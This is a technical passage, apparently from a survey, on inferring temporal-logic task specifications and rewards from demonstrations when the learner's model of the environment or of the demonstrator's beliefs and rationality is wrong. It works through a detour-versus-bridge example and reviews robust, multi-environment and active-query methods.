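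This bound lets the learner reject formulas without any examples of failure. For each candidate formula, the learner searches for a path that satisfies it and has a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. If it finds one, it rejects the candidate, because a demonstrator pursuing that formula would have done better. The learner then requires the next candidate to rule out that path. It starts with the shortest formulas and allows longer ones only when the shorter ones run out.

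The choice of $\delta$ involves the same trade-off as the coefficient. Suppose the detour takes 17 steps and the bridge 12. If $\delta$ is 0.2, any path shorter than 14.2 steps is a counterexample, so the learner rejects "goal" because of the bridge and looks for an additional rule. If $\delta$ is 0.7, the limit is 10 steps, so the bridge is not a counterexample and the learner keeps "goal". With too small a value, the learner infers a rule from careless wandering, and with too large a value, it misses a rule that the demonstrator was following. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating $\delta$ from repeated demonstrations. That would show how much her performance varies, but it would not reveal an unnecessary detour that she takes every time.

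They prove that the method returns a formula consistent with all the demonstrations, and the shortest one, if the grammar contains any such formula. The proof requires three things:

- the planner always finds a cheaper path if one exists;
- each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would lower its cost without changing the high-level plan;
- the true formula, regions and cost function are among the candidates.

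The planner used for complicated robots does not meet the first condition, although it worked well in tests. Also, the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations may not be the true one. In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that coffee comes before the goal, because the most efficient path on that map visited them in that order anyway. The learner found the rule after a demonstration on a second map, where the demonstrator had to double back for the coffee.

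Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator leave fewer formulas to choose from. If the learner assumes only that she completed the task, every formula that her path satisfies remains possible, including trivial ones. An intermediate assumption is that she visits or avoids a region at extra path cost only when the task requires it. With this assumption and $\delta = 0.7$, the learner recovered the full drink-making task for a robot arm from two human demonstrations in virtual reality. It needed three candidate formulas, which took about half an hour each. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant region, but the formula left it out because visiting it did not increase the path cost. A learner that counted clauses would have treated these visits as evidence for a rule.

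The method needs successful demonstrations and known, deterministic dynamics, so it could not use the demonstration in which the robot was blown off course. Chou and colleagues leave mislabelled demonstrations, and demonstrations made suboptimal by avoiding risk, to future work. Someone who takes the 17-step detour because she might get wet on the bridge gives a demonstration of the second kind. In a deterministic model where the bridge is dry, her detour looks needlessly long. With $\delta = 0.2$, the learner would reject "goal, staying dry" and might settle on a rule about the brown tile.

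### A demonstrator who is mistaken about the bridge

Suppose the bridge is safe, but the demonstrator thinks she will get wet on it with probability 0.3. She wants to stay dry, so she usually takes the detour. The learner knows the bridge is safe and assumes she knows it too. Five detours then favour "goal via brown" by 130 to 1, the same odds as when the bridge was slippery and the learner wrongly thought it was safe.

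The odds are the same because the calculation uses only the dynamics the demonstrator plans with and those the learner attributes to her. A better model of the bridge would have corrected the error in the earlier case, but it can't here because the learner's model is already perfect.

Her belief can last a long time because it makes her less likely to cross the bridge and see evidence against it. She crosses about once in 13 runs, so ten crossings would take about 130 runs. Even if all ten were dry, someone who believed the chance of getting wet was 0.3 could put this down to luck, since it would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

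Vazquez-Chanlatte distinguishes the workspace, the agent's model of it and the model used to predict the agent, and notes that these often differ in their distances and transition probabilities. In one of his examples, an agent keeps well away from obstacles. A learner could represent this by enlarging every obstacle in its model, but that might close a narrow corridor and make a possible task look impossible. He suggests adding a probability of slipping instead, so that the modelled agent keeps its distance where it can but still uses the corridor when there is no other route. This probability represents the agent's caution, and the real agent need not ever slip.

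The same approach can represent hurry. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that preferring to finish early is equivalent to planning as if the episode might end at any step. For example, two routes might both be certain to succeed, one in five steps and the other in ten. A demonstrator who plans for a 10 per cent chance of the episode ending at each step would put their chances of success at 0.59 and 0.35, and with a coefficient of 10 she would prefer the short route by 11 to 1. A learner that leaves out her hurry expects her to take each route equally often. If only the short route happens to cross a green tile, five runs of that route favour a rule about green by 32 to 1 for this learner, but by only 1.5 to 1 for a learner that includes her hurry.

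He also allows for imperfect observation. If an agent briefly enters a forbidden region and carries on with its task, the learner can suppose that the agent did not notice the region, instead of concluding that nothing was forbidden. Each of these additions makes the model more realistic if it describes the demonstrator correctly, but also gives the learner another way to explain the same behaviour.

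### When one error looks like another

The one-decision rule multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the two routes' chances of success, so the demonstrator's choices reveal only the product, not the coefficient and the chances separately. A detour rate of 92.4 per cent corresponds to a product of 2.5, which demonstrators with quite different coefficients could share.

| What she wants | Chance of getting wet that she believes in | Coefficient |
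|---|---|---|
| Goal, staying dry | 0.55 | 5 |
| Goal, staying dry | 0.30 | 10 |
| Goal, staying dry | 0.10 | 50 |
| Goal via brown | Any | 2.6 |

Observing this one choice more often would give a more precise estimate of the rate, but it wouldn't distinguish between the rows. The last row is the most troublesome because its formula is different. A learner that fits a separate coefficient for each formula could explain the detours equally well as careful avoidance of water or as a half-hearted preference for the brown tile.

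But a positive coefficient cannot change which option ranks higher in the model. If the learner assumes the demonstrator believes the bridge is safe, the bridge ranks slightly higher under "goal, staying dry", and no positive coefficient predicts a detour more than half the time. At best, refitting treats her choices as random, which reduces the odds for the spurious rule from 130:1 to 32:1. A wrong coefficient can therefore hide a small error about her beliefs, but if the error reverses her predicted preference, adjusting the coefficient cannot remove the mismatch between her predicted and actual choices.

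Research on rewards has reached pessimistic conclusions about such errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study demonstrator models including the soft recursion and the rule with noisy choices between optimal values. They call a model robust to a mistake if every reward the learner might infer under that mistake is close to the true one, judged by how the two rewards rank policies. Their analysis suggests that very mild mistakes can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner cannot recover both a reward and a demonstrator model from one data set just by preferring the simplest combination. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many demonstrator models are not robust even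 to arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

These results do not carry over directly to a finite list of formulas. Rewards can vary continuously, so there is nearly always another reward that fits slightly different assumptions. The second paper allows that some errors in the model may be tolerable if the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards that contains the true one. If the right formula in a finite list has a definite average lead per demonstration, a small enough error in the coefficient or the success probabilities cannot overturn that lead, because it changes continuously with both.

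In the detour example, the learner has a fairly wide margin for error about the demonstrator's beliefs, as it does about the coefficient. If she believes the chance of getting wet is 0.3, the true chance can be as low as about 0.05 before a learner that assumes she knows the true chance infers the wrong formula in the long run. Both margins depend on her occasional bridge crossings, so they don't apply to a learner that has seen only the first five detours.

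## Testing and reducing the dependence on assumed models

A learner that has seen only five detours can still test how much its conclusion depends on its assumptions by changing them and repeating the calculation. The first four parts of this section describe the steps of this test in order. The remaining parts cover ways to get better evidence, or to infer more cautiously, when the test shows that the top formula depends too heavily on the assumptions.

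### List the transitions behind the ranking

An analyst can change each transition probability slightly, measure how much the odds between the two highest-ranked formulas move, and then count how often each transition occurs in the demonstrations. The dangerous transitions are those whose probabilities have a large effect on the odds but which occur rarely or never in the demonstrations.

In the detour example, a learner that assumes the bridge never wets anyone gets odds of 130 to 1 for the spurious rule, "goal via brown". Raising the assumed chance of getting wet from 0 to 0.01 lowers the odds to 96 to 1. Raising the detour's assumed chance of success from 0.95 to 0.96 has the same effect, but the demonstrations tested the detour five times and never tested the bridge. Twenty test crossings would probably expose the error, since if the bridge wets people three times in ten, the chance of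 twenty dry crossings is less than one in a thousand.

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this idea by treating a limited set of demonstrations as if they came from a different environment whose transition probabilities exactly match the observed frequencies. If no demonstration includes a transition, any probability for it fits the data equally well.

To detect a missing wall, the learner also has to switch doubtful transitions on and off, because small changes to the assumed model will not reveal it. This includes transitions far from the demonstrations, since random behaviour may reach them and so affect the maximum-entropy score.

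### Recompute the ranking

Next, vary the important probabilities over their plausible range, together with the rationality coefficient. The table does this for twelve detours and one crossing.

| Coefficient | Bridge never wets | Wets with probability 0.1 | Wets with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350 to 1 for "via brown" | 120 to 1 for "via brown" | 19 to 1 for "via brown" |
| 5 | 280 to 1 for "via brown" | 18 to 1 for "via brown" | 1.4 to 1 for "staying dry" |
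| 10 | 14 to 1 for "via brown" | 17 to 1 for "staying dry" | 390 to 1 for "staying dry" |
| 20 | 19 to 1 for "staying dry" | 1.1 million to 1 for "staying dry" | 1.1 million to 1 for "staying dry" |

Each formula ranks first in half the cells, so the learner should report which assumptions put each formula first. Varying one number at a time can hide this dependence. With the coefficient fixed at 2, varying only the bridge leaves the ranking unchanged. The same is true with the coefficient fixed at 20, except that the other formula ranks first.

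### Average over the models

If the learner can say how plausible each model is, it can combine them:

$$\Pr(X \mid \varphi) = \sum_M \Pr(M)\,\Pr(X \mid \varphi, M) .$$

Suppose it has seen five detours, uses a coefficient of 10, and gives equal weight to a dry bridge and one that wets people with probability 0.3. For "goal, staying dry", the sum is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.924)^5 + \tfrac12\,(0.378)^5 = \tfrac12\,(0.674) + \tfrac12\,(0.0077) = 0.341 .$$

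"Goal via brown" has a likelihood of 0.9996 under either model, so the odds in its favour are

$$\frac{0.9996}{0.341} \approx 2.9 .$$

They were 130 to 1 when the learner was certain that the bridge was dry.

The learner has to average the likelihoods, not the odds. Averaging odds of 1.5 to 1 and 130 to 1 gives about 66 to 1, which would still look like strong evidence. The learner also has to average the likelihoods of all five runs taken together, because the bridge is the same in each run. Averaging within each run would give 8.6 to 1.

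Averaging helps less when the wrong model inflates the score of the wrong formula. When the model omitted the wall, ten demonstrations gave odds of 165 to 1 for "never touch red". Giving equal weight to models with and without the wall only halves this, to 83 to 1. But if the demonstrator bumps into the wall even once, the model without it has probability zero and drops out of the average. The bump has this effect because the transition probabilities, which cancel when the learner compares formulas under one model, don't cancel when it averages over several.

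The same method works for the coefficient. With equal weight on all twelve cells of the table, and ignoring whether the single crossing was wet, the odds are 1.7 to 1 for "via brown", which is close to a tie. Most of the support for "via brown" comes from the lowest coefficient. If the demonstrator's record on other tasks ruled out coefficients below 10, the odds would be about 190 to 1 for "staying dry". Learning how reliable she is would therefore be more useful here than seeing a few more detours.

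### Check whether the fitted policy reproduces the demonstrations

The odds only compare formulas with each other, so one formula ranks highest even if all of them predict the demonstrations badly. The last check is to simulate the policy fitted to the highest-ranked formula and compare its behaviour with the recorded demonstrations.

In the cell with a dry bridge and a coefficient of 10, "via brown" is favored 14 to 1, but under that formula the chance of even one crossing in 13 runs is about one in a thousand. Under "staying dry", the policy would take about five detours in 13 runs, rather than the 12 observed. Neither formula reproduces the demonstrations, which suggests that the model is wrong. If the bridge instead wets people with probability 0.3, "staying dry" predicts the observed 12 detours.

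Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. At a coefficient of 2, "via brown" predicts 11.3 detours in 13 runs, which is also close to the record. If the learner has data on only the first five detours, "via brown" fits them almost perfectly.

A related test checks whether any policy could produce the observed behaviour under the assumed dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* does this by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. The unknowns are the action probabilities in each state, and the equations require them to produce the observed frequency of visits to every state. But the published condition allows negative probabilities. For example, if the two available actions lead to a state with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, choosing them with "probabilities" of 5 and −4 would reach it 90 per cent of the time, which no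 real policy could do. A linear program that also excludes negative values is a safer test.

### Demonstrations in several environments

If two formulas agree on every trace possible in one environment, more demonstrations from that environment cannot distinguish them, but demonstrations from a second environment may. Researchers have worked out when demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish reward functions in this way.

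In one environment, many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies a value for each state to all of that state's actions, let $P$ be the matrix that averages the values of the next state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Adding $(E-\gamma P)v$ to the reward, for any vector $v$ of state values, leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity depends on $P$, so a second environment with different dynamics can reduce it. With perfect knowledge of the policies in both, a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

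$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\; E-\gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|S|-1 .$$

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this rank condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In the paper's counterexample, actions have no effect in one environment and a very small effect in the other. The rank condition holds, but the demonstrations are nearly optimal for the opposite of the true reward as well. A robot that pursued this opposite reward in a third environment would do badly.

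They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$ between the two sets of ambiguous rewards. If the demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward, then its loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)} ,$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Halving a small angle makes the guarantee about four times weaker. In a test on a grid, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind. The constants can be very large, so the bound says more about which pairs of environments to choose than about how many demonstrations to collect.

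For a single demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer to sufficiently similar dynamics when the size of the rewards is limited. Without that limit, a very large $v$ can turn a tiny change in $P$ into a large change in the best policy. This is why *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which does not limit the rewards, concludes that even nearly identical dynamics do not guarantee transfer.

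Formulas do not have this continuous ambiguity, but environments still help most when each makes a different behaviour hard. Suppose that every demonstration by the robot with two moves ends on the left after move one and on the right after move two. With a tenfold prior penalty for the conjunction of "left after move one" and "right after move two", ten demonstrations under a leftward wind favour the conjunction over "right after move two" alone by only 1.8 to 1. Five demonstrations under each wind favour the conjunction over either simple formula by 430 to 1, because each simple formula is easy to satisfy by accident in one of the winds.

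A second environment can also distinguish between specifications that explain the first environment's demonstrations equally well. Suppose a car with weak brakes never comes within 20 m of a wall at 10 m/s. One demonstration in which a car with better brakes stops from that speed at 15 m rules out the specification that forbids coming within 20 m at 10 m/s. But the learner has to know the dynamics in each environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that errors in the estimated dynamics carry over to the estimated angle, so two environments may look usefully different when they are not.

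### Choosing the next environment

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the demonstrator performs next. The learner first tries every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain aspects of the reward and gets a demonstration there.

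They prove that the resulting loss in the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. In an environment outside this set, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because none of the available environments reveal the aspects of the reward that cause it.

On a set of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of taking the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. In another test, where some training environments differed more than others, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 for this version, 0.20 for taking turns and 0.24 for using one environment throughout. When the environments were all about equally different, choosing environments was only slightly better than taking turns (0.029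 against 0.032).

These results assume small environments with known dynamics and a demonstrator with a known rationality coefficient. If the demonstrator is not optimal in the assumed sense, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how suboptimal she is.

The same strategy should work for formulas if the learner picks the environment where the leading candidates predict the most different behaviour. In the detour example, each detour past the wet bridge favours "via brown" by only 1.08 to 1. The learner could put a roof over the bridge, so that it is certainly dry, and tell the demonstrator. A demonstrator who only wants to stay dry would then cross with probability 0.62, and a single crossing would be evidence of 8,300 to 1 against "via brown".

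One finding does not carry over to tasks specified by formulas. The learner often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable, because the demonstrator's random movements there showed that she had no preference among the other tiles. With a formula, one impossible clause makes every trace a failure. On a map without a charger, the causal model therefore predicts random movement for both "recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava", so a learner using it would learn nothing about lava from a demonstrator who carefully avoided it.

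### What a policy reveals about a reward machine

Reward machines have a similar ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour after every sequence of labels possible in the environment. Even with the correct dynamics and a complete description of the policy, a learner can identify the machine only up to this equivalence.

In their block-stacking example, a robot must build configuration *a* and then *b* without passing through a forbidden configuration *d*. Once it has succeeded, or has passed through *d*, nothing it does can change its later rewards. It acts at random in both cases, so its later behaviour cannot be used to tell success from failure. More than 1,000 machines with up to four internal states fitted the policy. When the limit was three states, only one machine fitted, ignoring differences in state names, but it was smaller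 than the true one.

The learner can need much less behaviour than the guarantee suggests. For the patrol task on a 16-state grid, label sequences of up to six steps were enough to recover the true machine, far fewer than the 256 steps guaranteed to be enough. On a smaller grid with a hallway between the rooms, the learner used sequences of up to nine steps.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* reduces the work by choosing which histories to ask about. The learner looks for two histories that end in the same place, where half of the remaining candidate machines assign both histories the same internal state and half assign them different ones. It then asks for the demonstrator's action probabilities after each history. If the probabilities differ, the learner can rule out every candidate that assigned both histories the same internal state. If they are the same, it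 can't rule out any candidates, because two internal states can lead to the same behaviour.

On the patrol task, the learner started with 1,152 candidates and could ask about 250 pairs at each length. By length 13, it had reached the right machine in about 97 per cent of 30 trials, while random questions left an average of 378 candidates. It stored about 0.3 million informative pairs of histories, compared with 414 million for the exhaustive method by length nine.

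These comparisons use no transition probabilities, but they assume that only progress through the task can change the demonstrator's behaviour. If she gets wet on her first crossing and avoids the bridge from then on, the learner will mistake her new knowledge of the bridge for a new stage of the task. The questions are also hard for a person to answer, because people usually cannot state their action probabilities after a given history.

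### Asking about traces instead of behaviour

It is easier to ask a person whether a particular course of events would be acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) infers a formula from answers to such questions. The answers concern what counts as success rather than what someone would choose, so the method needs no demonstrator model or transition probabilities.

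The learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It takes the current best guess and a rival, finds a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks the teacher to label it. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent and the learner discards the rival without asking the teacher. The learner repeats this until no rivals remain. If the true formula is in the list and the answers are correct, the remaining formula is guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one.

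Roy and Huang tested 36 formulas with a simulated teacher. In all 180 runs, the learner found an equivalent formula among as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 when it could ask only about traces possible in a given environment.

Asking fewer questions by considering only possible traces can leave the task specification ambiguous. In a taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every possible trace, so a learner restricted to those traces treats them as the same. Asking about impossible traces can settle ambiguities that no demonstration in that environment could. The restriction also makes some errors in the learner's environment model more harmful than others. If the model omits a wall, the learner may ask a harmless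 question about touching a red tile that nobody can reach, but if the model contains a wall that does not exist, the learner may never ask about the tile behind it.

For the detour example, it is enough to ask whether it would be acceptable to cross the bridge, stay dry and reach the goal without passing a brown tile. If the answer is yes, "via brown" is wrong, whatever the learner believes about the bridge.

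The main uncertainty is how well people would answer. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, whereas a person might reject a trace because it looks reckless, even if it satisfies the task. The learner was also given the size of the true formula to within one symbol. Allowing one more symbol raised the time for the largest formulas from about 9 to 70 seconds.

Random testing is a poor substitute for searching for a distinguishing trace. A version that asked fewer questions by comparing the best guess with only three alternatives at a time returned 135 wrong formulas in the environment tests. Checking each against 300 traces of random behaviour exposed only 21. The other 114 each differed from the right formula on at most 0.2 per cent of random traces.

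### Allowing for a bounded error in the dynamics

If better evidence is unavailable, the learner can look for an answer that holds up under every model within a certain distance of its own. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, from 2020, measures that distance as

$$d = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|\,P^L(s' \mid s,a) - P^E(s' \mid s,a)\,\big| ,$$

where $P^L$ is the learner's dynamics and $P^E$ the demonstrator's. The paper proves that the mismatch costs the learner at most

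$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d$$

in total discounted reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This bound is often too loose to help. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 in a slip probability gives a bound of 18, when the largest possible difference between two policies is 20. In the paper's own example, the loss is ten times smaller than the bound at this discount factor.

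The robust method trains the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. On grid tasks, this kept performance fairly stable as the mismatch grew, while the standard method got worse. Performance still declines much as it does without an opponent if someone sets the opponent's strength too low, and the learner is slightly too cautious if they set it too high.

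*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a similar worst case to infer a task. Its method covers all dynamics within a fixed distance of the assumed ones at every state and action, and selects the task whose policy best matches the demonstrator's under the worst of those dynamics.

Both papers limit the model's error separately for each state and action. This works for an inaccurate slip probability but not for a wall missing from the model, because a move that always succeeds in the model and always fails in reality is the largest error the measure allows. To allow for an error that large, the learner would have to consider every possible environment.

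Worst-case reasoning can also choose the wrong formula. For five detours, the lowest likelihood across the two bridges is 0.008 for "staying dry" and 0.9996 for "via brown". A learner that maximised the lowest likelihood would choose "via brown", because this spurious rule does not depend on the bridge. Keeping both formulas and planning to satisfy both where possible would be safer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem for rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

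*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* proposes a constraint-inference algorithm that allows for a mismatch between training and deployment, as with the two cars with different brakes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that simpler methods of inferring constraints generalise less well, so using them to save effort in training may worsen the effects of such a mismatch.

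### Estimating what the demonstrator believes

None of these robust methods is designed for a demonstrator who is mistaken about the bridge while the learner is right. In that case, the learner has to infer her beliefs along with her task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) is an early example. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward together with the demonstrator's own model of the environment, using a prior on how accurate her model is. They found that assuming her model was highly accurate made the learned policy robust, and their algorithms did better than earlier ones on simulated robots.

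With formulas, that prior can decide the result. Suppose the learner knows that the bridge is dry but thinks the demonstrator might believe that it wets people three times in ten. After five detours, assigning that belief a probability of 1 per cent reduces the odds for "via brown" from 130:1 to 70:1, and assigning it 10 per cent reduces them to 13:1.

Testing the bridge cannot replace this prior, because the test doesn't show what she thinks the bridge does. To find out, the learner can ask her or watch her do tasks whose specification it already has, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine did to estimate their users' beliefs about the controls.
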